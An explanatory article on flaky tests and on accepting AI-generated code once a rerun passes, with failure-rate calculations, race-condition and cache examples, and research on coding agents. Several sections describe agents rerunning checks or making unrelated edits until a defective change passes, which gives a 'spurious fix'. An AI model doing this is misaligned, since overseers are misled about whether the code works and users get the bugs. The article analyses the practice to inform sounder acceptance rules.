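# Flaky tests and rerun-until-pass acceptance of AI-generated code

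## What is a flaky test, and what does rerunning until it passes mean?

A flaky test is an automated test that passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. Software teams commonly require a change to pass automated tests before it enters the product, so a flaky test can hold up correct work, and the usual remedy is to run it again. Suppose an AI system edits the payment page of an online shop, and one of several hundred tests fails. The system reruns the same tests without changing the code, they all pass, and the change goes into the product. The final pass doesn't show whether the first failure was a false alarm, meaning one not caused by a defect in the product code. The new code might charge a customer twice when two requests arrive at nearly the same moment, which happened on the first run but not on the second.

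Most of this story is ordinary practice in at least one company. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how an OpenAI team spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's programming AI, Codex, wrote the application, the tests and the configuration of the service that runs them. The team kept few checks that could block a change, often handled flaky failures with "follow-up runs", and let Codex merge many of its own changes. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly, but argues that it is often the right tradeoff where "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo does not report how many of the failures that disappeared on a second run were caused by real bugs.

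### Tests, checks and attempts

A test is a small program that runs part of the product and compares the result with the one its author expects. Large projects have many tests, and Micco (2016) reports in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that the average Google project had about 1,000. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically builds and tests every proposed change. A proposed change is usually a pull request, which is a set of edits waiting to be merged into the shared code. The acceptance check is the set of tests that a change must pass before it can merge. Lam, Winter and colleagues describe the ordinary practice, in which a change may merge if all tests pass, and developers look for a fault in their change if any test fails.

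An attempt is one run of the check on an unchanged version of the code. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a check typically consists of several jobs, such as compiling the code or running the tests, and each job has its own virtual machine and its own result. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) shows a typical case in which attempts 1 and 2 failed and attempt 3 succeeded.

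A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and tests, and proposes changes with little supervision. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines 4,882 pull requests from five such agents and describes a shift from AI that assists a programmer to AI that submits complete pull requests.

Most researchers call a test flaky if its outcome varies while the test code and product code stay the same, but some reserve the word for problems of timing or concurrency, according to *A Survey of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2021). The wider definition fits CI better, because a CI service keeps the code fixed but often lets other conditions change. For example, a test whose result depends on which tests ran before it gives the same result every time in a fixed order, but is flaky under the wider definition if the order varies. The same applies to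 a test that passes on one kind of machine and fails on another. Parry and colleagues point out that a cloud service may send each run to a different physical machine, so a consistent dependence on the hardware looks random to the developer.

### Why the same code gives different results

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014) provided the first extensive taxonomy of what causes flaky tests. Luo, Hariri and colleagues searched the history of the Apache Software Foundation's many open-source projects, written mostly in Java, for commits (recorded code changes) whose messages contained "intermit" or "flak". They found 486 likely fixes for distinct flaky tests, inspected 201 of them across 51 projects, and could assign a cause to 161.

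| Cause | What goes wrong | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous wait | The test starts work in the background and uses the result before it is ready | 74 |
| Concurrency | Several threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) interfere with one another | 32 |
| Test order | An earlier test changes, or fails to prepare, something that a later test relies on | 19 |
| Resource leak | The program does not properly release memory or database connections | 11 |
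| Network | A remote connection fails, or the code mishandles a local one | 10 |
| Time | The result depends on the clock, for instance on the date changing at midnight | 5 |
| Input and output | One part of the program still holds open a file that the test needs | 4 |
| Randomness | The program draws a random number that the test's author did not allow for | 4 |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Overflow, or the order in which the program adds rounded numbers, alters a result | 3 |
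| Unordered collections | The test expects a fixed order from a collection that promises none | 1 |

Asynchronous waiting accounts for 45% of the 161 commits, concurrency for 20% and test order for 12%. (The rows add up to 163, but the difference is too small to matter here.) In one of the randomness cases, the test failed only when a random one-byte number was 0. If all 256 values are equally likely, the test fails on average once in 256 runs, and a rerun after a failure would almost certainly pass.

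Machine load has no separate row in the table, but it contributes to several of the causes listed. A test in HBase, a database project, started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. On a slow or busy machine, the server took longer to start and the test failed. The developers replaced the pause with a wait of up to 180 seconds for the server to answer. In 20 of the 74 asynchronous-wait cases, developers only added or lengthened a fixed pause, which makes the failure rarer without removing it. Parry and colleagues describe a PySyft test that required an operation to finish within a set time. Its outcome depended so much on the machine's speed that the developers deleted it.

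These are shares of repairs, not of the failures a team sees in daily work. A repaired test counts once whether it failed every day or once a year. A failure that went away by itself when a download server recovered is not counted, because it needed no repair.

### Test, product code or environment

The variation can come from the test, the product code or the environment in which both run. In the HBase case it came from the test, which allowed only two seconds for the server to start. A server that took three seconds was still working correctly.

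The product code was at fault in Hive, a data-warehouse project. One loop went through a table of settings that several threads shared, and the program stopped with an error if another thread changed the table during the loop. As a result, several tests failed now and then. This is a race condition, a defect whose effect depends on the relative timing of concurrent operations. It is also an intermittent bug, a defect in the product code that appears only on some runs. Luo and colleagues traced 10 of their 32 concurrency cases to the product code. They caution that code may have several correct behaviours, and if a test accepts only some of them, the test needs repair rather than the code.

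Ge and Zhang studied CI failures using records of repeated runs from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Flaky tests made up 65% of the flaky failures they found, network trouble outside the tests 15.8%, and problems fetching external packages 6.3%. Another 4.7% came from settings outside the project's recorded code, and many of these failures were not random. Of the 35 they examined by hand, 16 happened because a pull request broke a project rule, such as by lacking a required label or approval. Once someone adds the label, the job passes when rerun on the same code because the conditions have changed.

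A rerun result alone does not show which of the three places contains the fault. The record is "fail, pass" whether the test's pause was too short, the product has a race condition or the network dropped out for a minute, because a rerun changes the timing, and often the machine, in all three cases. Ge and Zhang's sample included 15 concurrency failures, six of which involved one task changing a collection while another was using it, the same kind of fault as in Hive. All 15 failures disappeared when the job was run again, although the tasks still lacked the necessary coordination.

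A mixed record shows that the outcome varies, but an unbroken run of failures does not rule out flakiness. Ge and Zhang read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed on all of ten automatic reruns and judged that four were flaky. Reading does not always reveal the cause, either. Luo and colleagues spent several hours on each of 27 commits before giving up because they could not understand the cause. The three places are also not entirely separate. Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues (2022), in *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses*, cite a survey in which developers traced flakiness to interactions between system components, to the testing infrastructure and to other external factors.

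### Where the rerun happens

A single test is the smallest unit that a team can rerun. Micco lists several ways Google did this. Developers could rerun only the failed tests, have failing tests rerun automatically, or mark a test as flaky so that it counted as failed only after three failures in a row. Micco thought the last option "hardly a perfect solution", because it encouraged developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests. Google also had a tool for quarantining flaky tests, which means removing them from the set that can block a merge.

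A CI service can also rerun a whole job. According to GitHub's *Re-running workflows and jobs*, users can rerun all jobs, only the failed ones or particular ones, for up to 30 days after the first run and at most 50 times. Each rerun uses the same version of the code. If users rerun only the failed jobs, a job that passed on its first attempt keeps that result, so they don't learn whether it would have passed again.

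Coding agents add a level before CI, because an agent typically runs tests on its own working copy before it proposes a change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Jules, Google's coding agent, which carries out each task in a short-lived virtual machine. The paper calls flaky tests a critical reliability concern for any analysis that depends on running the code. The CI service has no record of these early runs, so a pull request whose CI history shows a single passing run may have failed earlier on the agent's machine.

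Retries at different levels multiply. OpenAI's *PR Babysitter*, distributed as *babysit-pr*, is a set of written instructions for Codex to monitor an open pull request, retry likely flaky failures up to three times, and ask the user for help when the retries run out. Including the first run, the job gets up to four attempts. If the job's settings also allow each test three tries, one test has up to twelve chances to pass.

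### Running again and editing first

Under the same instructions, the agent responds to failures caused by its own change by editing the code, submitting the new version and letting the check run again. This process and a plain rerun both end with a failed run followed by a successful one. But a rerun tests the same code a second time, while a run after an edit tests new code for the first time, and the earlier failure applies to the version that was replaced.

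Editing the code after a failure is more trustworthy than rerunning the test only if the edit removes the cause. Suppose a test fails on one run in ten because of a race condition, and the agent responds by rewording an unrelated error message. The next run still has a nine in ten chance of passing. If it passes, the history appears to show a failure, a fix and a success, although the agent has in effect only rerun the test.

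### From several results to one verdict

A rerun is a second measurement, which is not a problem in itself. Any problem comes from the rule that combines the results into one verdict. If a team requires every attempt to pass, or goes by the majority, it rejects the build that failed twice and then passed. A team that accepts a change as soon as one attempt passes would accept that build on the same results.

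That last rule is rerun-until-pass, which means running a test several times and declaring it passing if any run passes. In 2014, Luo and colleagues called this the most common approach to flaky tests. Google's option of reporting a failure only after three in a row is the same rule, since the test is accepted if any of the three runs passes.

How much harm rerun-until-pass does depends on two probabilities. The failure rate, q, is the probability that a given defect makes the check fail on one attempt. The background flake rate, f, is the probability that the check fails on one attempt although the change is correct. Each rerun gives a correct change another chance to pass despite flakiness, but it also gives a defective change another chance to pass despite its defect. Whether a team should accept that tradeoff depends on the sizes of q and f and on the drawbacks of other rules.

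## How does a rerun rule change which code is accepted?

Suppose a change has a defect that makes the check fail with probability q on each attempt. Assume for now that attempts are independent and that nothing else makes the check fail. The change then passes a single attempt with probability 1 - q. A team that allows up to k attempts and stops at the first pass rejects the change only if all k fail, which happens with probability q^k, so it accepts the change with probability 1 - q^k. A team that requires all k attempts to pass accepts it with probability (1 - q)^k.

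Suppose a bug makes the check fail nine times in ten. A team that runs the check once accepts the bug 10% of the time. With up to six attempts, the probability that all six fail is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the team accepts the bug 47% of the time.

| Failure rate of the defect (q) | One attempt | Any pass in three | Any pass in six | Ten passes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |
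| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 98.4% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 47% | practically 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reruns make no difference to a defect that fails the check every time. For a defect that fails a single run with probability q, allowing k attempts instead of one raises the chance of acceptance by q - q^k. With six attempts, the increase is greatest for a defect that fails about 70% of the time, whose chance of acceptance rises from 30% to 88%. A defect that fails once in a hundred runs already passes a single attempt 99% of the time, so reruns can add at most one percentage point. But when the check does catch that defect, one rerun has a 99% chance of letting it through.

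*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses the same formula to calculate how many reruns a failing flaky test needs for a 95% chance of passing at least once. A test that fails nine times in ten needs 29 reruns, whether the failures come from the test itself or from a bug in the product.

The chance of accepting defective code also depends on whether the team reruns the whole check or only the tests that failed. Suppose a defect makes each of two tests fail half the time, independently of the other. The whole check then passes on a quarter of attempts, and at least one of three attempts passes 58% of the time. If the team reruns only the failed tests and allows each test three tries, each has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once, and the chance that both do is 77%. Rerunning only the failures saves machine time but is more lenient, because the two tests never have to pass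 in the same attempt.

### A thousand changes

The share of accepted changes that are defective also depends on the mix of changes the team receives. For example, a team might receive 1,000 proposed changes, of which 600 are correct, 300 have a defect that the check always catches, and 100 have a defect that it catches half the time. If correct changes always pass, one attempt accepts the 600 correct changes and 50 defective ones, so 7.7% of the 650 accepted changes are defective. With up to six attempts, the team accepts about 98 defective changes among 698, or 14.1%. If it requires ten passes in ten attempts, it accepts about one defective change in every ten batches of this size.

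On these figures there is no reason to rerun tests until they pass, because the extra attempts gain no correct changes. The case for reruns depends on false alarms, where a test fails on correct code. Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, ran the test suites of 26 Java modules 4,000 times each. All 26 modules had at least one flaky test, and on average a suite failed in 5.4% of its runs. Failure rates varied widely, with half the suites failing in 1.4% of their runs or fewer and one failing in 50%.

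Suppose the background flake rate f is 5% for correct and defective changes alike. A correct change then passes one attempt 95% of the time, but passes ten in a row only 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A defective change passes an attempt only if neither its defect nor a false alarm causes a failure, which has probability (1 - q)(1 - f). For the bugs that cause a failure half the time (q = 0.5), that is 47.5%.

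| Rule, with f = 5% | Correct changes accepted, of 600 | Defective changes accepted, of 400 | Defective share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 570 | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| Any pass in two | 598.5 | 72.4 | 10.8% |
| Any pass in three | 599.9 | 85.5 | 12.5% |
| Any pass in six | 600.0 | 97.9 | 14.0% |
| Ten passes in ten | 359.2 | 0.06 | 0.02% |

The case for reruns is that without them the team rejects 30 correct changes, and someone has to search each one for a fault that isn't there. Every policy trades accepting bugs against rejecting correct changes. Requiring ten passes, for example, keeps out nearly all the intermittent bugs but rejects 241 correct changes.

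The table also shows that each further attempt accepts fewer correct changes for every defective one. With these figures, the second attempt accepts 28.5 of the 30 blocked correct changes and about 25 more defective ones. Attempts three to six together accept only 1.5 more correct changes and another 25 defective ones.

The number of failures before the pass therefore helps show whether a change is defective. Among the changes in this example that fail once and then pass, just under half are defective (24.9, against 28.5 correct). Among those that fail three times and pass on the fourth attempt, about 99% are defective, because a correct change almost never has three false alarms in a row. Rerun-until-pass accepts both groups, just as it accepts changes that pass the first time. These proportions depend on the invented mix. With 10 intermittent bugs instead of 100, about 8% of the changes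 that failed once and then passed would be defective.

The defective share, shown in the last column of the table, rises whenever a rule increases accepted defective changes by a larger factor than accepted correct ones. Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for systems that select among AI-generated answers by a majority vote of repeated checks, and the same comparison works for reruns. Going from one attempt to six multiplies accepted correct changes by 1.05 and accepted defective ones by 2.06.

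### The spurious fix

Running a test after a useless edit is equivalent to rerunning it on unchanged code, so a test that fails 30% of the time will pass after such an edit 70% of the time. When it passes, the edit is a spurious fix, meaning that it only seems to have cured the failure. A coding agent that keeps making useless edits and runs the test once after each will need 1.4 edits on average to produce a spurious fix.

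More runs can distinguish a real fix from a spurious one. If the edit did not change the test's failure rate q, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 - q)^n. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis "at the 5% level" if a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have a probability of 5% or less under that hypothesis. Rejecting the hypothesis that the edit changed nothing therefore requires the smallest n for which (1 - q)^n is at most 0.05, which is ln(0.05) / ln(1 - q), rounded up.

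| Old failure rate | Consecutive passes needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

For a small failure rate q, the number of consecutive passes needed is close to 3 divided by q, and measured rates are often very small. The 107 flaky tests that Lam and colleagues found had a median failure rate below 0.5%. The mean was 2.7%, raised by seven tests with rates of 10% or more. At a rate of 0.5%, a developer needs 598 consecutive passes. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reports 10,000 runs of the tests of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers. It found 62 flaky tests with a median failure rate of 0.09%, at which a developer needs 3,328 consecutive passes.

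These figures probably leave out many of the rarest cases. Four of the Qiskit tests failed only once in 10,000 runs, and a test with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never failing in that many runs. Smaller experiments miss far more. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) cites earlier findings that detecting half of the flaky tests in a suite takes at least 100 reruns on average. The Qiskit failure rates also had a second, smaller cluster between 10% and 100%, where a developer can learn something from a modest number of repeated passes.

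Evidence that the failure rate has fallen doesn't show that the defect is gone. If an edit lowers the rate from 30% to 3%, as lengthening a fixed pause might, the test will still pass nine times in a row 76% of the time. Trying many edits also weakens the evidence. An edit that leaves the rate at 30% has a 4% chance of nine straight passes, but if ten such edits are tried, the chance of seeing nine straight passes with at least one of them is 34%.

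The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the old failure rate. Suppose the only evidence for 30% is three failures in ten runs, and the edited code then passes all nine of its runs. If the edit did nothing, the three failures are spread at random among the 19 runs, and the chance that all three land in the first ten is 12%. That is too high to reject the hypothesis that the edit did nothing at the 5% level, so the developer would need more runs of the edited code, the unchanged code or both.

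### Are repeated attempts independent?

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* explicitly assumes independence because it had already filtered out bulk failures caused by infrastructure problems, which are the most likely to violate that assumption. A team that reruns its checks has not filtered out these failures beforehand.

The reruns by Lam and colleagues partly test the assumption that attempts fail independently. For many of their tests, the assumption looks harmless. Of the 84 tests that failed in more than one test order, 48 never failed twice in a row, which is roughly what independence predicts for failures this rare. Other tests clearly did not fail independently. Four tests in one module filled data structures with random numbers that depended on the clock. Inspection of two of them showed that they failed when run between about 58 minutes 20 seconds and 59 minutes 55 seconds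 past any hour. This window covers 2.6% of the hour, close to the measured failure rate. If attempts were independent, a second failure would follow the first 2.6% of the time, but these tests failed three or four times in a row because an immediate rerun usually fell within the same 95 seconds.

The suite that failed in half of its runs is a more extreme case. Three of its tests recorded every network port they used in a file that nobody deleted, and only 152 ports were available to them. On each machine, the tests passed for the first 50 rounds, ran out of ports during the 51st and failed in every round after that. For a 50% failure rate, the formula gives a 98% chance of a pass within six attempts. In practice, whether a rerun passes depends entirely on whether the machine has enough ports left.

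A test's failure rate can also depend on the order in which tests run. Lam and colleagues compared failure rates across three or more orders for 98 tests, and the rates differed significantly for 70 of them. A single q is therefore often an average over conditions that differ in order, load or time of day. For this reason, *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024), a study of the SAP HANA database, measures a failure rate over a stated period instead of labelling each test flaky or not. An earlier study at SAP HANA found that most system tests in the suite run before a change is merged show some flakiness if repeated often enough.

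If conditions persist from one attempt to the next, both failures and passes come in runs. This makes rerun-until-pass accept fewer defects than the formula predicts, and it makes a rule of repeated passes accept more. Suppose a race condition fails the check 90% of the time on a busy machine and 10% of the time on a quiet one, and each machine is equally likely. The average failure rate is 50%, as for the intermittent bugs among the 1,000 changes. If all attempts run on the same machine, the two rules give these results without false alarms:

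| Rule | Acceptance if attempts are independent | Acceptance if the machine stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Any pass in six | 98% | 73% |
| Ten passes in ten | 0.1% | 17% |

If every attempt repeats the first result, both rules accept exactly what a single attempt would. Correlation between attempts therefore reduces the harm of rerunning until a pass, but it also means that reruns clear fewer false alarms. It most weakens rules that rely on many passes. In the example of 1,000 changes, requiring ten passes on one machine would let in 17 intermittent bugs instead of 0.1. Correlation also makes the sample sizes for detecting a spurious fix too small. A test that fails 60% of the time on a busy machine and never on a quiet one fails 30% of the time on average, but if all nine runs use the same machine, they all pass half the time without any fix.

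The effect reverses if the conditions change after a failure. In the race-condition example, nine out of ten failures occur on the busy machine. If the team always reruns on the quiet machine, the next attempt passes 90% of the time, rather than the 50% that the formula gives. Rerunning only the failed test also changes the conditions, so it isn't an independent draw either.

Lam and colleagues recommend at most five reruns to find out whether a failed test is flaky, instead of the ten that Google used, because 87.8% of their flaky tests never failed more than five times in a row. The advice suits that purpose, since a pass within five reruns shows that the result varies. But if a product bug made the test fail half the time, the test would still pass at least once in five reruns in 97% of cases.

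### Tests that fail together

The size of f depends on whether the tests within one attempt fail independently, which is a separate question from whether the attempts are independent of each other. Ten flaky tests that each fail 0.5% of the time make the whole check fail in 4.9% of runs if they fail independently, but in only 0.5% of runs if they always fail together.

Parry, Hilton and colleagues (*Systemic Flakiness*, 2025) looked for flaky tests that fail together in an existing record of 10,000 runs for each of 24 Java projects. They compared the runs in which each pair of flaky tests failed and grouped the tests whose failures overlapped most. Of 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to a group, and the 45 groups had 13.5 tests on average. Two tests in Ambari, a tool for managing computer clusters, failed in exactly the same eight runs. If they had failed independently at that rate, they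 would have been very unlikely to share even one failure in 10,000 runs.

Four of the researchers inspected error messages and source code. They linked 25 of the groups to the network and 14 to outside software or services, and some groups had more than one cause. Only 10 of the 22 projects with any flaky tests had a group that met the researchers' threshold. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) counts 127 issue reports for SAP HANA that are each linked to several tests.

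Because flaky tests can fail together, a team can't estimate f by adding up their failure rates. One of Lam and colleagues' suites had 32 flaky tests whose rates added up to 46%, but the suite failed in 30.1% of its runs. If the tests had failed independently, about 37% of runs would have failed. Six of the 14 suites with several flaky tests showed no sign of shared failures, so the safest way to estimate f is to count failed runs of the whole check.

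When tests fail together in one run, that alone doesn't show that they will fail in the next. Parry and colleagues measured which tests failed together, not whether failures persisted across runs, and the machine restarted between runs in the data they used. But the causes they found could plausibly make a test fail several runs in a row. If a server is down for ten minutes, three reruns in that time all hit the same outage and provide little more information than one. A later rerun would clear the false alarm, and so might waiting longer before the first rerun.

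### Running one change again or writing another

A coding agent can also respond to a failed check by discarding its change and writing a new one. As with rerun-until-pass, the agent continues until something passes, but it gives each candidate only one attempt. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the probability of ending with a correct candidate. If s is the probability that a new candidate passes, and a is the probability that it passes and is also correct, then with up to N independent candidates for a task, this probability is (a/s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N). Raising N increases the second factor, which is the probability that at least one candidate passes, but doesn't change a/s, the share of passing candidates that are correct.

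Suppose each new candidate has the same odds as the mix of 1,000 changes, without false alarms. Then s is 0.65, a is 0.60, and 7.7% of accepted candidates are defective, whether the agent may write one candidate or six. Allowing six candidates raises the share of tasks that get a pass from 65% to 99.8%. Per 1,000 tasks, accepted defects rise from 50 to 77, and correct results rise from 600 to 921. Running a single candidate up to six times instead adds 48 defects and no correct results. If the agent may write new candidates and also run each one up to six times, 14.1% of accepted candidates are defective, however many it writes.

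The share of accepted code that is defective stays constant as the agent writes more candidates if all tasks are equally difficult, but it can rise if difficulty varies. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, 95% of candidates pass, and 5% of those that pass are defective. On hard tasks, 20% pass, and half of those are defective. With one candidate per task, 13% of accepted code is defective. If the agent keeps writing candidates until one passes for every task, the share rises to 27.5%, because most of the additional accepted code is for hard tasks.

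Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this rise on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. They generated at least 200 solutions per task with each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked whether they were correct with a much larger set of hidden tests. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong grew with the number of tries, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models. When they set the harm of a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

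Those errors came from gaps in the tests. One solution, for example, wrongly turned decimal numbers into whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Such a solution passes every time, so its q is zero and no rerun rule can catch it. The tests also missed a larger share of the wrong solutions from stronger models, although those models made fewer mistakes. Iyengar found that the share of wrong HumanEval solutions that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

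Gaps in the tests and intermittent bugs can both affect which code is accepted. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of generating many solutions to one problem, used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real repair tasks from open-source projects. In 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same candidate, and sometimes the reference solution failed them too. Two problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the items and passed reliably, but some of the models' solutions left them unsorted and passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order. An agent that writes a new candidate after each failure can still accept one of these solutions if it happens to pass on its first run. If the agent also reruns each candidate, the solution has more chances to be accepted, because one passing run is enough.

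## How do race conditions and order-dependent bugs get past a rerun?

A rerun often takes place on a different machine, with fewer tests and a fresh start. These differences can change a defect's failure rate, which the calculations so far mostly treat as fixed. A race condition may cause failures less often on the rerun than on the first run, and an order-dependent bug may not cause any.

### A lost update

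Suppose an online shop keeps its number of orders in a counter that several workers share. A worker is a thread that handles one order at a time, and each worker runs this code:

```python
def record_order():
    value = counter.read()
    counter.write(value + 1)
```

A test sets the counter to 0, has two workers each record one order at the same time, and expects a total of 2. The result depends on the interleaving, the sequence in which the two workers' steps happen.

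| Step | Passing interleaving | Counter | Failing interleaving | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 reads 0 | 0 | Worker 1 reads 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Worker 1 writes 1 | 1 | Worker 2 reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Worker 2 reads 1 | 1 | Worker 1 writes 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Worker 2 writes 2 | 2 | Worker 2 writes 1 | 1 |

In the failing case, worker 2 overwrites worker 1's result with the same number, so the count is one order short. Programmers call this a lost update. The double charge on the payment page happens the same way, when two requests both read that the order is unpaid and then each charge the card.

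Each of the two workers reads before it writes, so there are six possible interleavings, and four of them lose an update. The test still passes most of the time because the six are not equally likely. An update is lost only if one worker reads between the other's read and write. If that gap lasts one microsecond and the workers start 0 to 1,000 microseconds apart, with every difference equally likely, the test fails on average once in 1,000 runs.

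A busy machine can make the gap much longer. When more threads are ready to run than the machine has processors, the operating system pauses some of them, often for thousands of microseconds. If it pauses worker 1 just after the read, worker 2 has time to read and write before worker 1 resumes and writes its outdated result.

During a full run of the check, a test may compete with hundreds of others for the processors, but a rerun of the failed test alone removes that competition. Suppose the test fails in 5% of full runs and in 0.1% of runs alone. A rerun alone then passes 99.9% of the time. A developer who suspects a real bug and runs the test alone 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and may wrongly conclude that the original failure was a false alarm. In 100 full runs, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.6%.

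In *Automatically Reproducing Timing-Dependent Flaky-Test Failures*, Rahman, Massey and colleagues (2024) compared rerunning a project's whole test suite with rerunning each flaky test alone. They took 1,167 distinct failures from an earlier record of 24 Java projects and tried to reproduce each one at least three times. Running each suite 10,000 times reproduced 127 of them, and running each flaky test alone 10,000 times reproduced 115. One test in logback, a logging library, had failed once in 10,000 suite runs and never in 10,000 runs alone. This single case is weak evidence, since a test that fails so rarely can easily pass 10,000 runs by chance.

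Running a test alone doesn't always make it more reliable. In the same experiment, 160 of the known flaky tests failed at least sometimes when run alone, compared with 139 in the full suite. Many of the extra failures occurred because the same test restarted immediately after finishing, before the operating system had released the network ports. Repeatedly running a test alone makes this kind of race more common, even though it reduces races that depend on competition from other tests.

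Lost updates also occur in mature software. In *REINS*, Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026) report finding one in NSPR, a library that Mozilla uses for threads and network connections. Several threads could change the same word of memory without a lock, so one thread could overwrite another's request to interrupt a waiting thread. When this happened, the waiting thread never woke up and the program hung.

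### A cache that keeps an old price

Order-dependent bugs can get past a rerun even more easily. Suppose the shop keeps prices in a cache, a store of earlier results that saves repeated trips to the database. A coding agent tidies up the code and deletes the line that removes an old price:

```python
prices = {}     # the cache, shared by the whole module

def get_price(item):
    if item not in prices:
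        prices[item] = database.load(item)
    return prices[item]

def set_price(item, amount):
    database.save(item, amount)
    # deleted by the change: prices.pop(item, None)

def test_a():
    assert get_price("tea") > 0

def test_b():
    set_price("tea", 8)
    assert get_price("tea") == 8
```

Tea costs 5 in the test database. Test A loads that price into the cache and passes. Test B saves a new price of 8, but `get_price` returns the old 5 from the cache, so B fails. If the CI service reruns only B in a new process, the cache is empty, `get_price` loads 8 from the database, and B passes.

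The defect makes the check fail every time A runs before B in the same process, and never when B runs alone. Rerunning normally makes no difference to a defect that fails every time, but here the rerun runs B alone, so a single rerun is enough to accept the bug. Rerunning the whole check in the original order would catch the bug every time.

The isolated run is also the less realistic of the two. A server in the live shop may run for days, and a customer will probably look up the price of tea within minutes of it starting. After that, price changes have no effect on that server until it restarts. Test B passes only if nobody has looked up the price yet.

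GitLab's CI service automatically retries failed tests once in a separate process, according to *Unhealthy tests*, a guide for developers of the GitLab platform. The new process starts without the memory that earlier tests changed, but altered files or database records may remain. The guide also describes a test of a database query that passed on a fresh database but failed on one that earlier tests had used. According to GitLab, such a failure probably means the query needs to change, so the fault is probably in the product.

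### Polluters, victims and brittle tests

In *iFixFlakies* (2019), Shi, Lam and colleagues call a test a victim if it passes alone but fails after certain other tests. A polluter is a test or sequence of tests that leaves behind the state that makes the victim fail. A cleaner resets that state if it runs between the two. In the shop example, A is the polluter and B is the victim.

A brittle test, by contrast, fails when run alone and passes only after another test, called a state-setter, has prepared something it needs.

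| Tests run, in order | Result of the last test |
|---|---|
| Victim | Pass |
| Polluter, victim | Fail |
| Polluter, cleaner, victim | Pass |
| Brittle test | Fail |
| State-setter, brittle test | Pass |

Shi and colleagues found a brittle test in WildFly, a Java application server. It failed with an access-control error when run alone, but passed if another test had first looked up a name in the same directory service, because the lookup made the program initialise its security manager. If such a test fails once because of a network fault, it will fail every time it is rerun alone, even though the change is correct. Rerunning tests in isolation therefore hides the bugs that victims reveal and causes false alarms for brittle tests.

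Victims are much more common than brittle tests, at least in the public dataset that Shi and colleagues used. They collected its 110 order-dependent tests with iDFlakies, an earlier tool that runs tests in different orders, and found 100 victims and 10 brittle tests. Isolated reruns would therefore pass for about nine in ten of these tests, whether or not the product has a defect. In one case from Elastic-Job, a job scheduler, a test started a scheduler instance and never shut it down, which made a later test fail. The fault was in the polluting test, but the victim would pass if rerun alone, as in the shop's cache bug.

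Some repairs can hide such a bug more thoroughly than a rerun. Shi and colleagues' tool searches the test suite for a cleaner or state-setter and copies the necessary statements into a patch. It patched 58 of the 110 tests, and 69.5% of the patches were a single statement. This is a good repair when the tests are at fault. In the shop, a similar patch might clear the cache at the start of test B. The test would then pass in every order, but customers would still see old prices.

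### Query order and fixed timeouts

A database query that doesn't specify a sort order may return the same rows in a different sequence each time. Suppose a change to the shop's order page removes the instruction to sort by date, and the test checks that the newest order comes first. The test still passes whenever the database happens to return the newest order first, as it may on a small, freshly filled table. GitLab lists missing sort instructions as a cause of flaky tests and gives two possible repairs. The test can stop checking the sequence if it doesn't matter, or the product code can specify one if it does. Someone has to decide which repair applies, because a passing rerun doesn't show whether the sequence matters.

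A test can expose this fault more reliably by inserting the rows in a different sequence from the expected result. If the newest order is inserted first, a database that returns rows in the sequence they were inserted will seem to sort correctly, so the test should insert the newest order somewhere in the middle. The test still can't cover every sequence that the database might return from a large production table.

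Rerunning a test that has a fixed timeout can hide a slowdown. The logback test that Rahman and colleagues examined logs an error, waits up to five seconds for a background thread to send an email about it, and then checks that one email has arrived. If sending normally takes a fraction of a second, a failure probably means that the machine was overloaded. But if a change makes sending take 4.8 seconds on a quiet machine, the test fails on a slightly slower machine and passes when rerun on a quiet one, and the team accepts a serious slowdown. Recording how long sending took would reveal the slowdown even when the test passes.

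### Shuffled order with a recorded seed

A team that always runs its tests in the same order may never discover that one test depends on another. Shi and colleagues recall that many Java tests failed when projects moved from Java 6 to Java 7, because the new version changed the order in which JUnit, a common testing tool, ran them. Shuffling the tests on every run exposes such dependencies earlier. The test runner logs the seed, the number that determines the shuffle, so that a developer can repeat the order later.

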